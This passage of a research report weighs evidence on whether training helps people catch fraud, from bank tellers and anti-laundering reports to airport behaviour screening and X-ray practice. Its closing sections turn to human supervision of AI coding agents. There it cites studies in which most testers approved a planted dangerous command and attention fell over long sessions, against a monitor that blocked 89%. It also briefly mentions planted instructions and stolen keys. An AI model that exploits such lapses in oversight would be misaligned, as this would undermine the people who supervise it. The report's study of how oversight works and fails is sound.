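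AARP tested the course in 2018 with Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology. The pilot covered 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions, according to AARP, and compared trained staff with an untrained control group over six months. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* gives these results:

| | Trained staff | Untrained staff |
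|---|---|---|
| Average saved per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Total saved | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Improvement on a knowledge test | 133% | 33% |

Trained staff also reported more than four times as many suspected cases.

Trained employees saved 12 times as much on average as untrained ones. That is a fairer figure than the 16 times AARP often cites, which compares the groups' totals, so part of the gap comes from the trained group being larger. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 1,040 trained employees and 775 untrained ones.

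Even that figure may depend heavily on one customer. Next Avenue lists among the results a customer who avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist. If that case belongs to the pilot, it makes up more than half of the trained group's savings. Without it, trained employees saved about $385 each, still more than five times the untrained average. But if the same customer had gone to an untrained teller who also stopped the payment, the untrained group would have averaged about $710, and the course would have looked harmful. The case was also far from typical, since the average victim had less than $20,000 in her account.

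Neither AARP's announcement nor the university's explains how employees ended up in each group. If keen branches took the course and busy ones didn't, the keen branches might have caught more fraud anyway. Gunther (2026), in *Safeguarding Main Street*, told Congress that Virginia Tech had run a "random control study" of nearly 200 financial institutions. That would answer the question if it described the pilot, but Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* puts the number of institutions at 82. The institutions had also agreed to take part, and AARP's *The BankSafe Journey* describes recruiting them, so their managers probably cared more than most about fraud against older people.

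The researchers' method for counting the savings is also unclear. Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) credits a professor with help on "survey construction", which suggests that at least some of the outcomes came from questionnaires. Employees who have just taken a course on exploitation may be more likely to remember stopping a payment, and to call it exploitation, than untrained colleagues who did the same thing. About 70% of the cases where staff saved money involved a family member. A daughter who withdraws cash for her mother may be stealing it or shopping for her, and someone has to decide which before counting a blocked withdrawal as money saved.

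The fourfold rise in reports could also have happened because staff became more suspicious, rather than better at judging cases. AARP's announcement doesn't include the number of reports that concerned innocent families.

Gunther, who runs BankSafe for AARP, co-wrote the study. AARP gives the course away, so it has less to gain from a good result than a company that sells training, but it has used these numbers to promote BankSafe ever since. Its estimate of the money the course has saved rose from $450 million in June 2025 to $560 million in April 2026. These totals aren't new evidence that the course works. According to a footnote on AARP's page about an earlier estimate, that figure was based on the 2019 study and self-reported account data. An estimate calculated this way will probably keep growing as more people take the course, even if the course no longer works.

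The course probably helps. The gap is large, it remains when the biggest known case is excluded, and the employees learned something they could use immediately. But a repeat of the study would probably find less than a twelvefold gain, and a gain that large is even less likely at a different kind of business.

Even when trained staff notice a fraud and step in, they often fail to save the customer's money. Gunther puts their success rate at one in two interventions.

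### Calling the police from the branch

Under the Banking Protocol, which started in 2016, British banks teach branch staff the signs that someone is cheating a customer. Staff who see these signs make an emergency call, and police then come to the branch to investigate and arrest any suspects still there, according to UK Finance's *Expanding Banking Protocol scheme*.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a case from April 2025. Two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and came back to the bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both men.

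The scheme has grown a lot. The 2018 figures come from MoneyAge's *Bank staff save fraud victims £38m*, and the 2025 figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 4,240 | 12,034 |
| Money saved | £38 million | £58.8 million |
| Money saved per call | £8,960 | About £4,890 |
| Arrests | 231 | 136 |
| Calls per arrest | About 18 | About 88 |

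Bank staff's calls to the police nearly tripled, while the money saved per call almost halved, even before adjusting for inflation. One possible reason is that staff now call on weaker suspicions. That could still be worthwhile, since an unnecessary police visit costs much less than someone's savings. Fraud has also changed. If a criminal gives orders by phone from another country, a call to the police can save the money without leading to an arrest.

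The figures can't show which explanation is right. They leave out false alarms and the victims staff failed to notice, so they can't be used to calculate precision or a hit rate. There is also no comparison group of branches outside the scheme. Because staff got the training and the police response together, we can't tell how much the training would have achieved alone, and tellers who know the signs but have nobody to call might save far less money.

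### From an alert to a suspicious activity report

Money laundering means moving money in a way that hides its criminal origin. Banks in the United States and Britain must report it and train their staff to recognise it.

American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller deposits. If a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday and another $9,500 on Tuesday, neither deposit triggers that report, but a teller or the bank's software may raise an alert. An analyst then compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the café, which may simply have had a busy weekend. If the analyst still finds the deposits suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that collects these reports and makes them available to law enforcement.

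The bank usually has 30 days to file the report, and filing it doesn't stop the money from moving. The report is therefore much less effective for catching a crime in progress than a teller's refusal to hand over cash. It mostly helps investigators who are building a case or looking for a pattern across several banks.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year. Gunther cites a FinCEN review that found 155,415 filings linked to the exploitation of older people in one year, covering about $27 billion in attempted and completed transactions. It's hard to say what share of all reports are right. Banks rarely learn what became of the reports they filed, and many reports never lead to a prosecution, though even those may give a detective a useful address.

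The training is hard to evaluate, partly because banks are legally required to train their staff, which leaves researchers with few untrained employees for comparison. *From Cost Center to Risk Control* (2025), from the Institute for Financial Integrity, argues that banks often treat the training as a formality and use generic courses that don't match an employee's job. The institute offers its own training in financial crime, so it has an interest in persuading banks that their current courses are poor. But its criticism is consistent with the trial at UC San Diego Health, where a compulsory annual course made no visible difference to who clicked on phishing emails.

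American law uses a softer incentive to encourage banks to train staff about fraud against older people. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* points to a law that protects banks that report suspected exploitation, provided they have trained their staff. A bank gets this protection even if its employees remember little of the training.

### Why fear of fines can produce too many reports

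A bank can face a heavy fine for failing to report money laundering, while reporting an innocent customer costs it only the paperwork. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) worked out what a sensible bank would do under those rules. The title refers to the fable of a boy who raised so many false alarms that people ignored him when a wolf really came.

In the model, a single payment passes through a bank:

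1. The payment is either legal or laundering, and the chance that it is laundering is α.
2. The bank pays to examine the payment and gets a high or low signal of how suspicious it is. The signal is right with probability δ.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs c.
4. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. The chance that it uncovers the truth about an unreported payment is I.
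5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank F.

The fourth step assumes that much of the information in a report comes from the bank's decision to file it. Real reports also include a description, but Takáts argues that a few pages can't convey everything a bank knows about its customer.

Suppose the signal is low, which means that the payment looks innocent. It could still be laundering, with probability

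β = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

If the bank stays silent, its expected fine is βIF. It will therefore report the payment, despite thinking it innocent, whenever

F > c / (βI)

A hypothetical example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose 1% of payments are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, and a report costs the bank $100. A payment with a low signal then has about a 0.11% chance of being laundering. Even so, if the fine for failing to report a laundering payment is more than about $1.8 million, the bank saves money by reporting every payment it examines. Takáts lists real fines of $24 million, $25 million and $50 million. Those fines were for wider failures than one missed payment, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show why a bank might file a report when in doubt.

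About 8% of the bank's reports concern real laundering when it reports only payments with a high signal. If it reports every payment, the share falls to 1%, the same as for payments picked at random. The government then has more reports, but they don't help it choose which payments to investigate.

Raising fines helps at first and then does harm. With no fines, banks don't examine payments. Moderate fines make them examine payments and report the suspicious ones, and prosecutions rise. If fines go too high, prosecutions fall back to the level they were at with no fines, and society is worse off than it was then because banks are spending money on useless reports.

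Another odd result of the model is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes harder anyway, so a bank is already more likely to be fined for anything it missed. Raising the fine as well can push the bank to report everything.

Takáts found some support for this in American figures. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN worried that banks were filing reports to keep out of trouble, whether or not they found the transactions suspicious.

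These trends fit the theory but don't prove it. After the September 2001 attacks, American investigators had other urgent work, which could also have reduced prosecutions for laundering. The prosecution figures include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out cases in which a report helped convict a drug dealer of a more serious crime.

Better evidence from Italy suggests instead that pressure from inspections made banks more useful. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase wasn't limited to poor-quality reports.

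Both findings can be true. In Takáts's model, pressure improves reporting until the bank starts to report things it doesn't believe are suspicious. The Italian banks may not have reached that point. An inspector can also criticise a bank for filing useless reports, while a fine for missed cases penalises only the failure to report.

Takáts suggests lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would give banks a reason to avoid unnecessary reports, which make the useful ones harder to find. It would also charge banks for helping the police, but the authorities could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks would lose nothing on average.

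American regulators have since tried to ease the pressure on banks to report, without charging a fee. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies told banks that a transaction near the $10,000 limit doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report, and that they needn't document a decision not to file one. If analysts have to justify every decision not to file, filing may be easier even when a café's deposit obviously came from a busy weekend.

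A lab could make the same mistake with operators. If it punished them for every case they missed but never for a careless report, a nervous website-building company would soon send the lab anything with a bank's logo in it. Training the company's staff to judge better wouldn't help much, because they would have no reason to use their judgement.

### What a teller has that an operator lacks

AARP reports that a visibly shaken woman in her sixties went into a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She refused a cheque or a transfer, and couldn't say much about the boat. The branch manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office and after about 20 minutes learned that callers posing as a sheriff, a police captain and a judge had told the woman to feed the money into a cryptocurrency machine or face arrest. One of the callers was still on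 the line, on the phone she had left in her car.

Pitts had taken the BankSafe course that year, and it's easy to see how it helped, but many other things helped too.

The bank employee could see that the customer was frightened, but an abuse analyst at a website builder sees only a prompt, which looks the same whether the person who typed it is calm or frightened.

More importantly, the customer was the victim and wanted to keep her money, so the questions helped her once she began to think about them. When an operator questions a fraudster about a fake bank page, the fraudster has good reason to lie and may have a convincing story ready. He also learns from the questions that someone is suspicious, and he can take his project to another website builder within minutes.

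A video can teach bank staff to recognise fraud that follows a familiar pattern. One teller told Gunther (2025), in *Scammers Exposed*, that a customer had walked in "just like in the BankSafe video", and she helped him save nearly $30,000. The fraud involved an urgent demand, a large sum in cash and a cover story with no details. Some misuse of AI agents is nearly as recognisable, particularly fake login pages, but stolen keys and planted instructions don't follow a standard pattern.

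Bank staff also seem to get more practice. *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse* (Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy, 2019) surveyed 898 employees of five Irish banks and found that 66.5% had at some point suspected that someone was financially abusing a customer. Employees who had suspected abuse may have been more willing to answer the survey, and a suspicion isn't a confirmed case. Still, many tellers will encounter this problem during their careers, and they deal with one customer at a time instead of searching for ten bad sessions among 100,000.

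Finally, Pitts could keep the cash in the drawer while they talked, and if she was wrong, the customer would have lost only 20 minutes. Not every American bank employee has such a clear right to wait. Gunther described the lack of consistent guidance on holding suspicious payments as one of the industry's most pressing problems in 2025, and the American Bankers Association's *ABA Foundation Testifies on Protecting Older Americans from Financial Exploitation* records a request to Congress for clear federal authority to intervene. Investment firms already have more freedom because their industry regulator lets them hold a payment from an older or vulnerable customer's account for up to 55 business days in some circumstances.

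A website builder could copy this advantage fairly easily. It could keep a suspicious site offline for an hour while someone reviewed it, and an honest designer would lose very little. It would be harder to pause an agent halfway through a job for a customer who needs the result now. Pausing requests from a thief with a stolen key would also mean cutting off a key that the operator's own product may be using.

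These differences suggest that the BankSafe result applies best to an operator's support staff when they take a complaint from a victim. The staff can ask questions, and the victim wants to help and will probably answer truthfully. Staff who judge the operator's own customers are more like the analyst looking at the café owner's deposits, and the evidence that training helps such analysts is much weaker.

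### When banks pay for the fraud

Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most customers whom criminals trick into sending them money, for example by posing as a seller who doesn't exist. This is called authorised push payment fraud because the customer makes the payment willingly. The repayment limit is £85,000, as Seers reported for Reuters in 2026. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* adds that the sending and receiving banks share the cost, and that payments abroad aren't covered.

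Before these rules, a bank that failed to notice a £10,000 fraud might have lost only a customer's goodwill. Now, if the two banks split the cost equally, each loses £5,000. A course that helped staff stop a few such payments a year would pay for itself, so the bank has a reason both to run the course and to check that it works.

The receiving bank's position is especially relevant to operators. Its customer is the fraudster, or someone who lends the fraudster an account, and the victim is usually a stranger. The duty to pay now gives the bank a direct reason to look for accounts that take in money from strangers and empty within minutes. Without that duty, it would have much less reason to care what its customer did to other people.

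The results so far are mixed. In the first year of the reimbursement rules, banks repaid 88% of the losses covered. But total losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, of which banks returned £354.3 million. UK Finance concludes that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud".

The figures don't prove that conclusion, because losses might have risen even more without the rules. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection software, recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Its sample and definitions differ from UK Finance's, so the two percentages don't give a success rate, but banks may have stopped a larger share of scams than before. Losses from some kinds of fraud, including impersonation of the police or a bank, fell to record lows, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance credits the falls to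 banks' investment in prevention and to customer education, but criminals may have moved to scams that worked better.

False alarms also cause a bank more trouble when it is trying to avoid reimbursing customers than when it is trying to avoid fines for failing to report. An unnecessary report takes an hour or so of paperwork and the customer never finds out, but an unnecessary block on a payment leads to a call from an angry customer, who may be about to lose a house purchase. Since both missed fraud and false alarms hurt the bank, it has a reason to want staff who can tell fraud from legitimate payments. It may still block too many payments if the refunds hurt more than the complaints.

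A review of the rules was under way in 2026, and the banks wanted other companies to share the cost. According to UK Finance, 66% of these frauds begin online and another 17% by phone or text, yet only banks must repay the victims. UK Finance has an interest in this because it represents the companies that pay, but its complaint describes most operators' position well. When someone loses money through a fake shop on a website builder, the bank may have to repay them, but the website builder has no such duty, even though it could have seen the shop before it opened.

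## Does training help transport workers catch attackers and traffickers?

Airport staff look for people who are trying to get past them, whereas bank tellers mostly meet victims, who want to keep their money. Results from airports may therefore be a better guide to how well an operator's staff could catch dishonest customers. Training has clearly helped baggage screeners, who look for weapons in X-ray images. There is much less evidence that it helped officers who watched passengers for signs of bad intent.

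### Reading passengers' behaviour

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at American airports, began sending officers to airports in 2007 to spot passengers who might be planning an attack. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million.

The officers worked in pairs, looking for 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, and gave a passenger points for each one. Anyone whose points passed a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and a "casual conversation", which together took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if the points passed a higher threshold or if they found something like a fake passport. TSA's planners assumed that an officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds.

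The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four reviews of more than 400 studies and reported that people can tell lies from the truth about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Lord (2013), in testimony to Congress also titled *Aviation Security*, explained that the 54% came from three of the reviews and that the fourth had found nothing significantly better than chance. One review also found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without it. Some popular beliefs about the signs of lying are backwards. For example, many people expect liars to move their hands and feet more, but in experiments they move them less.

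TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published a more favourable study in 2011. Officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers they had picked for their behaviour and 71,589 they were supposed to have picked at random. Picking by behaviour was between 4 and 52 times better at finding "high-risk" passengers, depending on whether the term meant people with fake documents, those with illegal items or those the police arrested.

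GAO found that the comparison was unfair. Passengers picked for their behaviour already had enough points for a search and needed only a few more for the police to be called. Randomly picked passengers started with few points or none, so they needed far more. The police could arrest only the passengers they were called to see, so the behaviour group would probably have had more arrests even if offenders had been equally common in both groups.

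The officers also knew how each passenger had been picked, and may have searched the random ones less carefully. Some officers chose their "random" passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind. 61% of the random group travelled between July and September, compared with 33% of the behaviour group, so the results could partly reflect seasonal differences between passengers.

GAO then reanalysed the data on 41 of the signs. It linked 18 of them to at least one high-risk outcome, but 20 were more common among passengers without such an outcome. It didn't trust the data enough to say which signs worked, partly because officers could record only eight behaviours per passenger.

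DHS rejected the recommendation to limit the programme's funding. According to GAO, DHS argued that the auditors had made statistical errors and overlooked unpublished research, and that the published studies didn't reflect airport conditions. It also argued that officers were looking for fear and stress, not lies, and that removing one layer of security could weaken the others.

The point about airports has some merit, because a volunteer who lies in an experiment has much less to fear than a terrorist. But some of the studies involved high stakes, including a police interview with an accused murderer. And officers who look for stress at an airport will find many stressed passengers, most of them worried about missing their flight.

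In the 2011 and 2012 financial years, officers at 49 airports referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They sent about 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. That is about 36 hours of extra screening for each arrest. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants and suspected drugs, so many of those arrested may have been no threat to a flight. When other agencies investigated a passenger for links to terrorism, TSA rarely if ever heard the outcome, so its officers had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

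Officers also applied the signs very differently. Some made no referrals, while others made as many as 26 in 160 hours of work. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently.

Vague signs also leave room for prejudice. Five of the 25 officers said that colleagues at their airport were picking out passengers by race, nationality or appearance, though GAO didn't verify this. TSA fired a manager at Newark airport after an internal investigation concluded that the manager had told officers to do it. In a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, security officials were more likely to follow up on passengers picked for their behaviour than on passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when researchers compared the first group with passengers who looked like them.

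TSA later cut its list from 94 signs to 36, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. In 2017 it gave GAO 178 sources to support the new list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence in three of them. Another 137 were sources such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Eight of the signs had some valid support and 28 had none. GAO later recorded that TSA ended the programme in 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening.

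Ten years after developing the programme, TSA couldn't show that its officers reliably noticed nervous attackers, though a good officer may still sometimes notice one.

### Checking the passenger's story

Security staff seem to do much better when they test what passengers say about themselves. *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) tested this approach in a randomised trial at European airports. According to Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, 79 of 162 security agents at seven airports were randomly chosen for a week of lessons and a week of on-the-job training. The others kept using scripted questions meant to bring out nervousness or other suspicious behaviour.

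Over eight months, paid volunteers tried to get past the agents with false stories about their backgrounds. They had a week to prepare, and their pay doubled if they succeeded. Agents with the new training caught 66% of them, while the other agents caught about 5%.

The new interview takes about three minutes and starts with friendly conversation. The agent then asks open questions that the passenger couldn't have predicted, and tests the answers. If someone claims to have studied at Oxford, for example, the agent might ask how to get from the train station to the university by public transport. A liar tends to say less and less after a few such questions.

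Agents met only about one volunteer for every 1,000 genuine passengers, so this was a fair test of whether they could catch something rare. Their performance also didn't seem to decline over time. In slides for a 2015 workshop, Ormerod and Dando reported detection rates of 63% in January and 74% in June.

Agents in both groups judged only a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers to be deceptive, much as they had before the trial. So the training probably improved their judgement rather than just making them more suspicious. Most of the people they stopped could still have been innocent. If they wrongly stopped 0.5% of genuine passengers, only about 12% of the people they stopped would be the volunteers.

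The trial may have been a little unfair to the older method. The psychologist Mark Frank pointed out to Bower that the volunteers were in no danger of arrest, so they may not have shown signs of fear for the other agents to notice. The volunteers also told false stories, which the interview method is designed to expose, whereas an attacker who travels under their own name could answer most questions truthfully. Ormerod and Dando market the interview method through a company, so they have an interest in its success.

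An analyst at a website builder could use the same method. If a customer says a bank has hired them to make a login page, the analyst could ask who at the bank will approve the design and which system the page will connect to. But the airport method relies partly on surprise, and a customer who answers by email has time to think or to ask a chatbot to invent the details. Phoning the customer would probably work better, and calling the bank would work better still.

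### Finding weapons in X-ray images

Baggage screeners have a simpler task, because a gun in a cabin bag is forbidden whatever its owner intends. But many objects look strange in an X-ray image, and most new screeners have never seen a homemade bomb.

At one European airport, 97 screeners practised for about 20 minutes a week with a program called X-Ray Tutor, while 112 colleagues used a conventional training program for about the same time, according to their employer. X-Ray Tutor shows the screener 150 to 300 bags per session. After each bag, it shows whether the screener was right and highlights any weapon. As the screener improves, it shows weapons at more unusual angles, covered by other objects and in more cluttered bags.

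All the screeners took the same test before the training and again after three and six months. The two groups started with similar scores. After three months, the average X-Ray Tutor user was better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones than roughly 85% of the other group, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The other group, which trained with a program used at airports around the world, hadn't improved. Researchers repeated the experiment with 163 screeners at another airport and found almost the same gap, although the comparison group there used a different conventional program and improved slightly.

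The scores took false alarms into account, so the X-Ray Tutor users didn't improve just by rejecting more bags. They improved most at finding homemade bombs and least at finding knives. At first they were much worse at finding bombs than guns, but after six months they were slightly better at finding bombs.

They also got better at finding weapons that weren't in the program but looked like ones that were. An operator would need this skill too, since criminals rarely build the same page twice. However, in another experiment, people did much worse when researchers replaced familiar images with new ones from the same category. The training may help only when the new object looks a lot like an old one.

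There are reasons to be careful with these results. Half of the bags in the test contained a weapon, but weapons are very rare at real checkpoints, and people often miss rare things. The researchers kept the actual detection rates secret for security reasons, so the trained screeners may still have missed many bombs. X-Ray Tutor is a product of the Swiss research centre CASRA, according to its *News & Newsletter*, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the centre.

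Later research followed 5,717 screeners for four years and again found a strong improvement with the same program. It compared screeners who had done different amounts of training, and the most motivated may have trained most, which could explain part of the improvement. But the two airport experiments had comparison groups, and the large gap between the groups at both airports is good evidence that the training worked.

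The amount of practice probably helps explain why these results are so much better than those for phishing. Six months of weekly sessions adds up to nearly nine hours and at least 3,900 bags, with feedback after each one. Employees at UC San Diego Health got only one fake email a month. But practice time can't be the whole explanation, because the screeners who used the conventional programs supposedly trained for just as long.

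### Fake weapons in real bags

Many airports also test screeners during their normal work, using software called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

1. The software picks a small share of passengers' bags, usually between 1% and 4%, and adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image.
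2. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button.
3. The software immediately shows whether it had added a fake one.
4. If it had, the screener checks the same bag again without the fake. If it hadn't, staff inspect the bag.

If the screener lets the bag through, the software records a miss. The fake weapons give screeners regular feedback and let them see weapons more often, which should make real ones easier to find.

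Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners who were good at finding the fakes were also good at finding real items. They analysed about 1.2 million fake images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags.

The screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those who did better on the fakes also did better on the real items. If an average screener had a 79% chance of passing a covert test, one who scored one standard deviation (the typical spread between screeners) higher on the fakes would have had about an 85% chance.

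Screeners tended to find more of the fakes than of the real items, so a screener who finds 90% of the fakes won't necessarily find 90% of real weapons. This may be partly because some fakes look artificial. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of them looked unrealistic. Scores on the fakes also rose over the four years, either because the screeners became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the pictures.

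A score based on a handful of fakes depends mostly on luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, as long as they weren't too easy. They recommend a more precise score when the result affects someone's job, which took 214 fakes on average. The typical screener saw 345 in six months.

The software had no useful record of false alarms because it counted every bag that a screener rejected, including bags with too much liquid in them. A screener could therefore score high by being very observant or by rejecting a lot of bags. Since all the screeners worked with the fakes, the study can't show how many real weapons they would have found otherwise.

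### What undercover testers got through

Screeners in the United States have done far worse in covert tests. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA staff in 67 of 70 attempts. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited a source who said security had failed more than half the time in a new round of tests. Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source said, "You are in the ballpark."

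| Tests | Number of tests | Share in which staff found the item |
|---|---|---|
| One European airport, 2015–2019 | 1,184 | 79% |
| US airports, reported in 2015 | 70 | 4% |
| US airports, reported in 2017 | Not public | Less than half, perhaps about 20% |

The American figures come from leaks. The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms weaknesses in both the screeners' performance and their equipment but gives no failure rate.

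Differences between the tests probably explain at least some of the twentyfold gap between European and American screeners. The American testers in 2015 were specialists trying to defeat the screening, while the European airport recruited and instructed its own testers. The European figure also covers only items in bags that went through an X-ray machine. The American tests in 2017 also counted failures of equipment and procedures, and practice with X-ray images won't help a screener find a weapon that the machine doesn't show.

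Covert tests can be badly run too. In 2015, TSA found faults in its own testing process, according to a later GAO review, *Aviation Security*. But bad results at least give an agency something to fix. GAO noted in 2017 that TSA had data on how well its baggage screening worked but none on how well its behaviour officers did. Behaviour officers are harder to test, because a mock bomb is easy to put in a bag but a volunteer as frightened as a real attacker is hard to find.

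### Signs of human trafficking

Blue Lightning, a US government programme, trains airline staff to recognise and report signs of human trafficking, and the non-profit Truckers Against Trafficking trains lorry drivers to do the same.

A proper test of such a course would compare trained and untrained workers by counting the confirmed cases and the innocent people each group reported. The number of people who take the course doesn't show whether it works, and neither does the number of calls they make afterwards, since a call may be about a family on holiday.

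A flight attendant faces a problem much like the behaviour officer's. A frightened girl whose companion answers every question for her may be a victim, or she may be a shy child who hates flying and is travelling with her father. If the crew are influenced by whether the two look related, they will tend to suspect mixed-race and adoptive families. If they are wrong, police could meet an innocent family at the gate and question a child about her parent.

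The airport behaviour programme failed, which is a reason to be wary of lists of signs. But that doesn't show that trafficking courses fail, because a trafficking victim may want help, whereas an attacker wants to stay hidden. A worker who finds a way to speak to the victim alone, as the bank manager in Ohio did by taking her customer into a private office, could learn much more than one who only watches.

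### Is misuse of an agent more like a weapon or an intention?

Some misuse is as easy to describe as a weapon in a bag, such as a copy of a bank's login page at an unrelated web address, or a request on the lab's usage log that matches no customer's project. An operator could collect hundreds of examples, mix them with harmless ones and tell staff after each attempt whether they were right. If people learn to read logs and web pages as well as they learn to read X-ray images, a few hours of this training could help a lot.

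Unlike a gun at an airport, a bank's login page isn't forbidden in itself, so after a trained employee finds one, someone still has to find out who the customer is. The airport trials suggest that this person should check facts the customer can't easily fake, and pay little attention to whether the customer seems nervous or has an unusual name.

An operator can avoid some of these judgements by changing its rules. For example, a website builder could ban any page with a bank's logo until the customer proves that they work for the bank. Staff would then only have to find the logo and check for proof. A student who copies bank pages for practice would have to copy something else, but that seems a minor inconvenience.

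A rule like that would not work for romance scams or questions about viruses, because honest customers have similar conversations and ask similar questions. A course on these could easily become another list of 94 signs. Different staff would flag very different customers, and they would seldom find out whether they had been right.

Criminals can also change a website much faster than they can redesign a bomb. Every homemade bomb in the X-Ray Tutor experiments had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source. A phishing page doesn't even need a password form. Some Lovable pages instead sent visitors to a fake login page elsewhere. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its fake weapon images each year. If an operator replaced its training examples at that rate, they would soon be out of date.

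## How well do people catch misuse when they watch AI agents?

Nobody appears to have published a trial testing whether training helps operators' staff catch more misuse. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who supervised agents while using them to write code or browse the web. They missed most of the dangerous commands and hidden faults that researchers planted. People whose only job was to judge whether an agent's plan was dangerous did far better. This suggests that many of the misses probably happened because people weren't looking closely.

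### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

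Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A monitor that checked the same commands blocked 89% of them, and that rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also used the results to argue for making its monitor the default, and it gives no false alarm rate for the monitor or the testers. But the monitor probably doesn't block almost everything, since only about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a blocked action. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is also too large for the artificial setting to explain easily.

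In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which could be sensible because most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. Although many of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, they suggest that people read plans more carefully than they read repeated requests to run commands.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to notes by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble instead. *Measuring AI agent autonomy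 in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by the Greek Courier, cautions that some users may simply be changing a default setting they dislike. An interruption could mean that someone spotted a dangerous action or just changed their mind.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that they trust the agent.

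Sometimes even an attentive person can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Training wouldn't help someone judge that request unless they could open the script.

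### Knowing about incidents didn't go with more care

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who reported knowing of none.

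This is the opposite of what an awareness course is supposed to achieve. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, and only 46 developers knew of none. But it gives little reason to expect much from a course that mostly tells staff about past attacks.

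Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code weren't clearly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without close review.

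### Checking the work afterwards

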